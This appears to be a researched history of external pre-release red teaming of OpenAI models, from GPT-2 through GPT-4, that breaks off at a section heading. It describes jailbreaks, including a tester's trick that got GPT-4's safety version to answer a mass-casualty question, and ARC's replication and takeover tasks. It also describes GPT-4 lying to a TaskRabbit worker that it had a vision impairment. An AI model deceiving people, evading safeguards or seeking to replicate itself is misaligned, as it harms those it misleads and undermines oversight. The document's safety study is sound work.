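# External Red Teaming of AI Models Before Release: History and Track Record

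## What external red teaming is and how a campaign runs

In external red teaming, an AI developer asks people who do not work for it to try to make its model fail or cause harm, so that it can find and fix the weaknesses. This counts as pre-deployment testing when it happens before the public or paying customers can use the model. The practice developed around frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) date the company's practice to the launch of the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, though some preliminary risk assessments were done earlier for the language model GPT-3.

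The term "red team" comes from war games. Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century played Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for their own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours for its Cold War exercises, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) follow the term from there into computer security and then to chatbots. They think it lost part of its meaning on the way, because a military red team questions a plan before anyone carries it out, while an AI red team usually gets an existing model and looks for bad outputs. This is an accurate description of outside testers, who arrive once there is something to test and, as a rule, are not asked whether to build it.

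### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

Suppose a company has built a chatbot for a chain of pharmacies, and the bot must never help a customer get a prescription drug without a prescription. The company asks a hospital pharmacist to red team the bot by spending two days trying to get that help anyway. The bot refuses her direct request, but when she claims to be writing a crime novel, it explains how her character would forge a prescription. An engineer at the company then writes 400 variants of the novelist's request to use as an evaluation. In the first run, 37 of them get an answer, and in a second run after more training, 4 do. Later, an auditor asks for the records to check whether the company ran the 400 requests on the version it sold, who saw the result, and whether its own rules permitted a launch with 4 requests still getting an answer. The pharmacist's red teaming was external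 because the company does not employ her, and pre-deployment because customers could not yet use the bot.

In her two days, she found a kind of failure that nobody had listed, but she could not tell how common it was. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, acknowledges that red teaming alone measures neither the probability nor the severity of a harmful output.

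Published definitions mostly fit the example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. But it uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or its maker, which would include the pharmacist's work. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation more narrowly, as one particular test or measurement within a broader assessment. The narrow sense, a test that someone can repeat, is more useful for distinguishing measurement from open-ended attack.

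"External" is harder to define. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates first-party evaluators (the developer's own staff) from second parties under contract to the developer and from independent third parties. By these definitions, most outside testing before release is second-party work, because testers need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model, and consent usually comes with a contract. OpenAI nevertheless calls these testers "third party". The label matters because *FLARE-AI* lists the absence of conflicts of interest as an advantage of third parties, and testers whom the developer has chosen and paid do not necessarily have that advantage.

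OpenAI's use of "red teaming" has also shifted. In 2024 the term meant structured probing for harmful capabilities and harmful outputs, as it does in *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. By OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it meant stress-testing particular safeguards, and the company had separate names for other outside work: independent evaluations, in which an outside laboratory applies its own methods; methodology reviews, in which outsiders check the company's methods; and expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks and fill in surveys. A biologist exploring what a new model knew about pathogens would have been called a red teamer in early 2024 and an expert prober in late 2025. The broad sense suits the history better because the narrow one would exclude METR, a nonprofit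 that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend).

### Choosing the risks and the people

Ahmad and colleagues describe four steps in a campaign. The company chooses testers suited to the risks it wants to cover, decides which versions of the model they will see, gives them an interface with instructions and a format for their notes, and then turns the results into evaluations.

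Before inviting outside testers, OpenAI's staff draw up threat models, which are structured guesses about who might use the new system to harm whom, and how. They base these on early test results, problems with previous models and the uses they expect, then use them to decide whom to invite. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. Misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more for DALL·E 3, a later image generator. When OpenAI recruited a standing network of testers in 2023, it looked for people with expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, and for a mix of countries, languages and backgrounds. Technical skill was helpful but not required.

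The white paper encourages testers to add to the list of risks once they begin. But the people who built the model set the initial list, and if none of them thought of a danger, the testers may not include a specialist who would recognise it.

### Choosing the version

A developer trains a model, trains it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, and then adds filters and monitoring. The developer saves checkpoints along the way and may give testers any of them. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, and testers at each level can miss different problems.

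| What testers get | What they can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, no safeguards | Emerging capabilities, in time to influence later training | How the product will behave, and often the full extent of what the model can do |
| Pre-release model, partial safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold; abilities that further training has added | The protections still to come |
| Pre-release model, safeguards in the model and around it | Whether some of the surrounding protections hold too | Policy enforcement, and detection of and response to misuse, which may exist only in the live product |
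| Released product | How the whole system stands up, enforcement included | The chance to warn anyone before users have it |

The early model is awkward to use before further training, so it may fail at a dangerous task for that reason alone, and a tester can mistake the failure for safety. Developers avoid this problem by providing a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to answer any request, harmful or not. The white paper's four levels don't include this kind of model, but OpenAI gave one to biology experts for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Testers can use it to find out what a system could do if misused, but not whether the safeguards would prevent that misuse. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction in its report on third-party assessments. It says that people attacking safeguards need a model with representative safeguards in place, while people measuring underlying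 capability may do better with a model that has had limited safety training.

Microsoft tested both the raw model and the product when it built Bing Chat on GPT-4. More than twenty of its specialists first probed the raw model, looking for as many kinds of failure as they could find. Later, more than fifty tested the product in weekly rounds. They started from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This is good evidence that testing only one version of a system is not enough, but it isn't evidence about external testers, since nearly all of these testers were employees.

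External testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the gravest risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who have some of an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe such evaluators.

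### Instructions, and what becomes of the findings

The interface affects what testers find. Through an API, which lets software call the model, testers can run prompts automatically and in bulk. Testers using the consumer product interact with the model as an ordinary user would. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that show several answers to the same prompt side by side, with set questions about them. A company may give loose instructions when it wants to hear about risks it has not thought of, or it may specify the threat and the format of the report. Testers typically record the prompt and response, categorize the problem, rate its severity and explain the rating.

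OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they may write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a summary of the white paper, puts this step before any automated testing, which makes sense because a test needs an agreed right answer.

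OpenAI followed this whole sequence with DALL·E 3. Open-ended testing exposed gaps around misleading images, self-harm imagery and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) that produced sexual content. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers'. A language model passes users' requests to DALL·E 3, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check that this model either refused each bad request or rewrote it sufficiently. Testers of GPT-4 had found that it could encrypt and decrypt text in schemes such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. OpenAI followed up with evaluations in which the model encrypts or compresses a passage and another model tries to recover it.

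A campaign's value depends on what the organisation does with the findings. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is merely a performance unless the organisation tracks each issue, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new problem. Under OpenAI's four steps, findings lead to new policies and tests, but testers have no vote on the launch and the company is not obliged to delay it. Ahmad and colleagues seem aware of this gap, since they end by saying that red teaming needs externally specified thresholds and some accountability for the risks it uncovers.

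### Why bring in outsiders, and why not

One reason to use external red teamers is that when a model gains a new ability, such as running code or editing part of a picture, nobody has a reliable benchmark for it yet, and people with varied experience are a reasonable substitute. Another is that they can supply expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI told NIST that a single organisation would struggle to hire world-class experts in every subject that bears on safety, and some of the relevant knowledge, such as knowledge of weapons, is classified.

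Credibility is another reason to use outsiders. Brundage and colleagues argue that close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and that a safety team whose employer wants to launch may be pressured to narrow its questions or sign off early. Inviting outsiders is a decent remedy for the groupthink but a weaker one for the conflict of interest because, as Brundage and colleagues also say, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

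The reasons for using insiders are mostly practical. Insiders can start at once and already have access to early results, and the company need not show an unreleased product to strangers. Ahmad and colleagues say that intellectual property or legal considerations sometimes make outside testing impractical. They also mention that testers may suffer psychological harm and that early access can give them an unfair head start. Outsiders may also lack the necessary equipment. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This required large training runs that few outside groups could repeat, so OpenAI did them itself and asked outsiders to review the method. Their feedback changed the final procedure.

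### What to ask of each campaign

Developers who report that outside experts tested a model before launch can mean very different things. Comparing their reports requires knowing who chose the testers, which version they tested, how long they had, what they were paid, what they found, what the developer changed as a result, and who could publish.

Much of this overlaps with the "audit card" that Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed for evaluation reports in *Audit Cards* (2025). The card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. *Audit Cards* scored twenty reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a point and 2 for a comprehensive account. The scope of the evaluation averaged 1.25, access and resources 0.35, and selection and pay 0.15.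 Seventeen of the twenty reports scored zero on selection and pay, including those from METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute, UK AISI. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, but they show that reports most often omit the facts readers most need to judge the auditors' independence.

Testing time matters because a short test can only set a lower bound on what a model can do. When UK AISI raised the budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that it was still rising at the top of the range.

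OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors money or free use of its models. It says that payment never depends on results and that some assessors decline it, so an unpaid tester may have chosen not to be paid. OpenAI also says its contracts require written approval before an assessor publishes. METR (2026) says at the start of its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It then lists what it received: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one with the guardrails off) and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored described access as clearly.

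The hardest thing to establish about a red-teaming campaign is what the developer changed because of it. Companies usually describe the effect of testing in a system card, the document they publish with a model to set out its risks and safeguards. They typically write that red teaming "informed" the safeguards, but their own staff were working on those safeguards at the same time. Unless the card names a finding and the fix that followed it, readers cannot tell how the released model would have differed without the external testers.

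## GPT-3 and DALL·E 2: the first invited testers, 2020 to 2022

In 2019, three years before it assembled a red team for DALL·E 2, OpenAI let a few outside researchers study GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, before the public could use it. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce disinformation, so it published four versions over nine months, from the smallest in February to the full model in November. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and the full one about 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, the gaps between versions gave it time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

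OpenAI named four research partners that August. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers would believe machine-written disinformation, a group at the University of Oregon looked for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect GPT-2's text statistically. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI gave the partners the full model to analyse before releasing it, and wrote that their findings could plausibly change its plan to publish.

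OpenAI went ahead with the plan, although Cornell's results gave some reason to hold back. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models, and about three months later it released the full model. MIT Technology Review credited the partners with quantifying threats that had been speculative, which seems fair.

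OpenAI also kept tight control over who could contribute. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that OpenAI staff had to approve each partner's project and that the licence forbade any other use of GPT-2. The lead author of Grover, a similar text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, recalled that OpenAI had offered the team only a demo of a smaller version. The team decided it could not do its research that way and built its own model. Graduate students at Brown University who wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access replicated it and put their copy online for anyone to download, so restrictions meant to protect the staged release helped to undermine it.

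*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access to a model, partly because auditors might otherwise seem at risk of losing access if they published unflattering outputs. OpenAI did not adopt anything like this for its next two major releases and chose the outside testers itself.

### GPT-3: researchers and customers at the same time

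GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and in June opened a beta version of its API to approved users, who never received a copy of the model. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, but academics could apply for free access.

The Middlebury centre was among those OpenAI approved. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested whether GPT-3 would make extremist propaganda easier to produce. The centre had already shown that GPT-2 could write convincing manifestos, but only after further training on a large collection of real ones. That training took 10 to 12 hours on a modestly powered rented machine, chosen to match what a group without state backing could afford. The resulting model wrote in the tone of a manifesto whatever the prompt,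 and a version trained on white supremacist texts could not easily be switched to another ideology.

With GPT-3, McGuffie and Newhouse needed only a few examples in the prompt to steer its output. When they asked plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the model gave mostly neutral and accurate answers. When they put three slanted questions and answers before the same questions, it answered as a believer would. Given threads from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, it wrote new ones with several posters who each had a distinct voice. Given two real antisemitic posts in Russian and instructions in English, it wrote more posts in Russian, though with more grammatical mistakes than in its English text. To avoid picking only the most alarming results, they took every example of the model's output from their first or second attempt at a prompt.

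The comparison of effort is convincing because the same centre had done a similar job with both models and knew how much work each had required. The evidence that GPT-3's text would radicalise anyone is weaker. McGuffie and Newhouse compared the outputs with four features of online radicalisation taken from earlier research, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. They did not show the text to readers, as Cornell had done with GPT-2's articles, but they recommended a survey to find out how believable it was.

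McGuffie and Newhouse also called OpenAI's preventative measures "strong" and thought copycat models without safeguards were the greater danger. The API had just written neo-Nazi forum threads for them, so their praise makes more sense as a judgement about who could use the model and under what supervision. Shevlane explains that the API let OpenAI vet developers, scan the text going in and out, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. But McGuffie and Newhouse were approved researchers, and their experiments did not test whether OpenAI would have caught an extremist who got access under a pretext.

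Their study came after the API opened in beta but before November 2021, when OpenAI stopped requiring approval for access. It was early, but it was not pre-deployment testing in the usual sense, because selected developers and companies could already use GPT-3 commercially. In Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the reporter describes asking Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, the previous year whether it made sense for scholars to probe GPT-3 for bias while businesses were using it. Agarwal replied that OpenAI's strategy had been to let the two happen "in parallel", and that this should perhaps change for future models.

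The one advantage of the parallel approach was the number of people it brought in. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that more than fifteen universities had joined the academic programme, some with ten projects under a single senior researcher. The same employee said OpenAI's own staff had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, and that outside users then got much better code out of it by designing better prompts. A small team of invited testers could easily have missed this too. Such discoveries are a good reason to keep studying a model after launch, but they don't help a company decide whether to launch. By the time the Middlebury researchers had their results, OpenAI had already decided to give its first customers access.

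### DALL·E 2: 23 outsiders before the preview

OpenAI reversed the order for DALL·E 2, inviting 23 outside researchers to red team the system in February 2022 before opening a preview in April. This gave the testers about two months to influence the first release.

According to Vox, one of their main suggestions was that OpenAI should at first give access only to trusted users, and OpenAI agreed. In its early weeks, about 400 people could use the preview, including OpenAI employees and board members as well as academics and creative professionals the company had picked. None of them could use it commercially. This was a more cautious start than GPT-3's, whose first users included commercial developers.

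OpenAI published a document on the system's risks and limitations alongside the preview, in which it acknowledged that DALL·E 2's outputs "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes" (BigDATAwire, 2022). The document illustrated gender and racial bias with sets of pictures the system had made for "lawyer" and "flight attendant". OpenAI therefore knew about the bias when it released the system but had not solved it. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias and that much of the work for now was being open with users about the remaining problems.

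OpenAI's researchers had already filtered sexual images out of the training data, partly because such images could disproportionately harm women. The filtering also made the model generate fewer pictures of women in general. Testers who saw only the finished model might have noticed the shortage of women but would have had difficulty tracing it to the filter.

The risk document also acknowledged that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest more in similar technology, a danger that testers could not address by probing the model for bad pictures. Brundage told Vox that one reason for going ahead was that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release the system because they could see competitors catching up. The testers did advise OpenAI to admit fewer people, but a smaller preview still showed competitors what was possible.

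### From 400 users to 1.5 million

When DALL·E 2 launched, OpenAI's content policy prohibited violent, pornographic and political images, and its filters blocked prompts that appeared to break the rules. Smithsonian Magazine reported that users could not ask for recognisable people by name, and that each picture carried a watermark identifying it as AI-generated, though someone could crop it out.

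The rules on faces were less clear from coverage at the time. The Decoder reported that DALL·E 2 was said to be unable to generate photorealistic faces. But in its May *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), OpenAI said it had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces, so the system could probably make them. The restriction apparently applied, at least in part, to what users did with realistic faces, and so depended on their cooperation. OpenAI could reasonably rely on that with a few hundred chosen users, but much less so with the general public.

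OpenAI first relaxed the limits on who could use DALL·E 2. By the May update, users had made more than 3 million images, and the company had improved its text filters and was ready to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. The beta followed in July, when OpenAI still banned depictions of real people, Michigan Public (2022) reported. In September OpenAI dropped the waiting list. By then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, more than 1.5 million people were using the system and making over 2 million images a day. OpenAI did introduce the trusted-user stage that the testers had asked for, but replaced it with open access in less than six months.

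### Which changes came from the testers

The small preview is the change that can best be traced to the red team, because Vox reported both the recommendation and OpenAI's decision to follow it. But OpenAI would probably have restricted access at first whatever the testers had said. It had also introduced GPT-3 to a limited group, a resemblance The Decoder noted when it reported on DALL·E 2's announcement. Brundage also favored a limited preview because it let researchers learn about problems nobody could predict in advance. The testers' advice may well have made the group smaller and more carefully chosen. It didn't obviously delay the product, since The Decoder reported in April that OpenAI planned the market launch for the summer, and the beta opened in July.

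The red teamers almost certainly had no influence on how OpenAI filtered the training data. OpenAI says it trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images, after removing violent and sexual ones and changing how much weight the model gave to some of the others. A developer has to do this before or during training, and the testers arrived once there was a model to test. OpenAI had planned the filter itself, and the testers could at most find what it had let through.

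It is harder to tell who discovered the bias, because the testers, OpenAI's own staff and the first users could all have noticed it. In July, three months after the preview began, OpenAI introduced a fix that made the system produce a more varied set of people when a prompt, such as "firefighter", didn't specify race or gender. OpenAI credited early preview users who had flagged images, and did not mention the red team when explaining the fix. The testers may have raised the same problem in February.

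OpenAI evaluated the fix itself and found that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This is a large relative improvement, but without the starting rate it is hard to know how often the pictures were still stereotyped. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, outside researchers noticed that the system seemed to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts. If so, OpenAI had changed the requests but not the model's associations. Testers who had seen only the February version could not have assessed the fix, because it was added later.

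DALL·E 2's later record on sexual images is fairly good. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that researchers eventually got some explicit pictures past its safeguards, but reports no known evidence that anyone successfully used the system at scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent. The paper lists outside red teaming as one of many safeguards. OpenAI also filtered the training data, the prompts and the finished pictures, blocked celebrities' names, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept the model on its own servers. Several of these measures would have made such abuse difficult even without the 23 testers.

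## GPT-4: fifty experts and a disputed process, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside testers the same month, and released the model on 14 March 2023. That left about seven months for testing and safety work, compared with about two for DALL·E 2, and OpenAI brought in more than twice as many outside testers. The *GPT-4 System Card* gives OpenAI's account of the testers' work. Several testers have since given their own accounts, and one of them, Nathan Labenz, describes a much less impressive programme.

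### Who the testers were

OpenAI said more than 50 experts took part. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, economics, education, healthcare, human-computer interaction, AI alignment and the policing of online platforms.

Most public information about the testers' terms comes from *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a *Financial Times* report based on interviews with more than a dozen of them. Murgia found that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that OpenAI paid most of those she interviewed about $100 an hour. If all 50 had worked on those terms, the programme would have used 500 to 2,000 hours of expert time and cost at most $200,000 in fees. One full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours in a year. The actual number of hours was probably higher, since Labenz says he worked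 80 hours a week for two months, without pay.

OpenAI was frank about the group's biases. It had picked people for their research or experience, so they tended to have advanced degrees or industry backgrounds, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. OpenAI says this probably influenced how they interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thinks how it recruited testers favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. The admission is useful, but OpenAI chose the testers itself and had months to recruit more widely.

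The testers worked with early versions of GPT-4, including one that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few safeguards, and later with versions that had some of the safeguards. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, but does not report that any outsider tested it. The system card does not cover the model's ability to interpret images or customers' ability to retrain it for their own purposes.

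### What they found

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. When he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. OpenAI describes similar work by an unnamed tester, who started from a harmless leukaemia drug and used GPT-4 with several chemistry tools to find alternatives that were available to buy.

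Murgia writes that White got GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that its testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Both accounts may be right, because White had tools that most testers did not, and suggesting a molecule falls well short of making it and showing that it works.

Other testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more mistakes. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was that GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to people without scientific training. The comparison supports this conclusion reasonably well, but it is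 much weaker evidence about whether anyone could go on to build a weapon, because the testers chose the questions themselves and the benefit they found was time saved on reading.

Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, studied how someone might use GPT-4 in a cyberattack on military systems. She told Murgia that she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to". The security specialists whose findings appear in the system card were less impressed, because GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It was better at deceiving people, and one tester used it to draft phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing information) aimed at employees of a particular company. Kahn and other security testers also noticed that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months of testing,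 which is the best outside evidence that OpenAI was improving the model while they worked.

Roya Pakzad, who founded a nonprofit on technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi for bias about gender, race and religion, including attitudes to head coverings. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions. The model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said that at one point GPT-4 "acted like a white person talking to me" and gave prejudiced answers about particular groups.

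Neither of them published figures, so it is hard to know how common these failures were. But OpenAI acknowledges that it designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from an American point of view, and had not tested them robustly in other languages. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does report how well GPT-4 answered exam questions in 26 languages. OpenAI could presumably have checked in some of those languages whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

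Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, was more positive. He tried hard to get GPT-4 to persuade him to go to conversion therapy, sometimes posing as a religious person or a Southerner, but the model kept resisting. He thought OpenAI had done well at removing overt toxicity, although GPT-4's portrayals of men and women still reflected social disparities. Many of the testers Murgia interviewed considered the safety assessment rigorous.

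They all worried about what would happen once companies connected models like GPT-4 to outside services. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI released plug-ins that let ChatGPT book and order things through companies such as Expedia and Instacart, and said it had tested them first. Dan Hendrycks, another tester and the director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted much more robust evaluations before AI systems could act on the internet. White's experiment supported his view, because the outside tools had made GPT-4 considerably more dangerous.

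### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

OpenAI also gave early access to ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could acquire money, copy itself to new servers and keep itself running without human help. Beth Barnes, who led the team and had previously worked at OpenAI, explained this choice in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023). She said the harm from most technologies is limited because a person has to decide when to use them, but an AI system that seeks power on its own would not have that limit.

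ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. The program ran on a cloud server and had a little money and an account for using a language model. The researchers looked for the hardest steps on the easiest route to a takeover and turned them into tasks. These included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a particular person, hiding GPT-4's traces on the server it was using, and hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

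The researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help. It could not browse the web, so a person carried out its commands, such as "click on this". Sometimes the researchers had it generate several options and picked the most promising. They also corrected some of its mistakes, such as invented facts, to see whether it would otherwise succeed. Barnes says they wanted an upper bound on what the model could plausibly do, since someone might soon fix these faults by other means. This was a sensible design, because it is more reassuring if a model fails even with help.

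GPT-4 failed anyway. For example, its plan for a phishing campaign read like an article warning potential victims, and it got the steps in the wrong order, sending out the link before building the website. ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, and OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI says ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge what the released GPT-4 could do. The caveat is unusually honest, but it means that OpenAI launched GPT-4 before ARC had run the experiments that OpenAI considered necessary for a reliable judgement.

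The team's later work supported the original result. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave agents built on language models 12 tasks related to replication, and the agents completed only the easiest. But the researchers warned that these tests could not rule out such abilities in the next generation of models. Barnes wanted developers to pass an evaluation before training a much larger model, since using that model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it. METR, which accepts no payment for this work, lists the GPT-4 test as its earliest model evaluation report.

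### The TaskRabbit worker

One episode from ARC's tests became much better known than the result. In the system card's version, GPT-4 messages a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 answers that it has a vision impairment, and the worker helps. Cox covered the story for Vice, which called the worker "unwitting". *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post about such retellings, quotes one that calls the episode perhaps the most frightening thing GPT-4 did in testing.

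People did much of the work in the test, according to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own log. GPT-4's task was to get someone to open an account with 2captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and send back the login details. GPT-4 wrote the job description and offered $20, and a person operated the browser on its instructions. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, another blog post, ARC had given the model the details of a debit card with a balance of $250. The researchers had also suggested TaskRabbit, and later had to remind GPT-4 that it could ask a human for help.

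But nobody told GPT-4 to lie. When the researchers prompted it to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person without being told to when the truth would have hindered its task. It is not evidence that the model could have devised the scheme or carried it out by itself, and a single conversation cannot show how often it would lie. ARC was testing for roughly the ability to escape human control and did not find it, which people also leave out when they retell the story as a robot's escape.

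### Nathan Labenz's account

Nathan Labenz had co-founded Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements with AI. Waymark was an OpenAI customer, and in August 2022 OpenAI gave it a preview of GPT-4. Labenz was so impressed that he asked to join any safety review, and OpenAI added him to the red team. He told the full story more than a year later, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), he wrote that the red-team project "wasn't up to par".

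Labenz counted about 30 participants, only half of them engaged, and thought most had little idea how to prompt a language model well. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the testers saw three or four versions of the model in two months and were told not to run benchmarks. He got around this by entering benchmark questions by hand. When one tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, Labenz was sure the tester was using the new model wrongly.

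Labenz's count of 30 participants and OpenAI's count of 50 are probably both accurate. He left about two months into the roughly six-month programme, so others could have joined later. OpenAI also treated ARC's work as part of its expert red teaming, and Labenz may never have dealt with ARC's staff. The system card thanks 41 testers by name, including him.

OpenAI partly supports Labenz's low opinion of the testers' skills. It says the experts struggled to use the base model (the version before any training to follow instructions) effectively, so it gave them an easier version. But an expert in nuclear weapons or human rights can recognise a dangerous or prejudiced answer without being good at prompting. OpenAI could have paired such experts with someone like Labenz, who says he wrote half of the messages in the testers' channel for a while.

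The first version Labenz tested would do anything he asked. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it eventually recommended assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. Late in his time on the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version and expected it to refuse requests in every unsafe category. This version refused when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible. But when he added a couple of words to make it look as though the model had already agreed to help, it answered. Other simple tricks also worked. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not reproduce the problem, and he sent them screenshots.

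Labenz nevertheless supported releasing GPT-4, because he thought it was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He was worried about the next model. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions GPT-4 must meet before launch, and what it would do if it could not control a more powerful successor. OpenAI's staff said they could not tell him. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it.

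Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme for talking to people outside the company. Another tester had reported him. The board member told him she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would look into the matter internally. OpenAI could reasonably expect confidentiality from people with access to an unreleased product, and Labenz had discussed it with several outsiders. But he had also taken a safety concern to the board, which was responsible for overseeing the company, and OpenAI had given him no better way to raise it. The details of the removal come from Labenz alone.

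Labenz later took a kinder view of OpenAI. When the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, using the weaker GPT-3.5, he tried his old prompts on it. Users found plenty of jailbreaks, but the safeguards were far better than those he had seen as a tester. He concluded that OpenAI was trying out the safeguards on a less capable model first. He also learned that Microsoft researchers had been studying GPT-4 in depth, and OpenAI told him that it would run future programmes differently. In late 2023, he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's effort had been "certainly not negligent" and "pretty good".

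Labenz had a reason to be kind to OpenAI, which still featured Waymark on its website, and he admits he had kept quiet partly to protect the relationship. But he published the embarrassing parts along with the praise, and his change of mind fits what Kahn and other testers saw. He had watched the first two months of a longer process, when the safeguards were at their worst.

### What changed before launch

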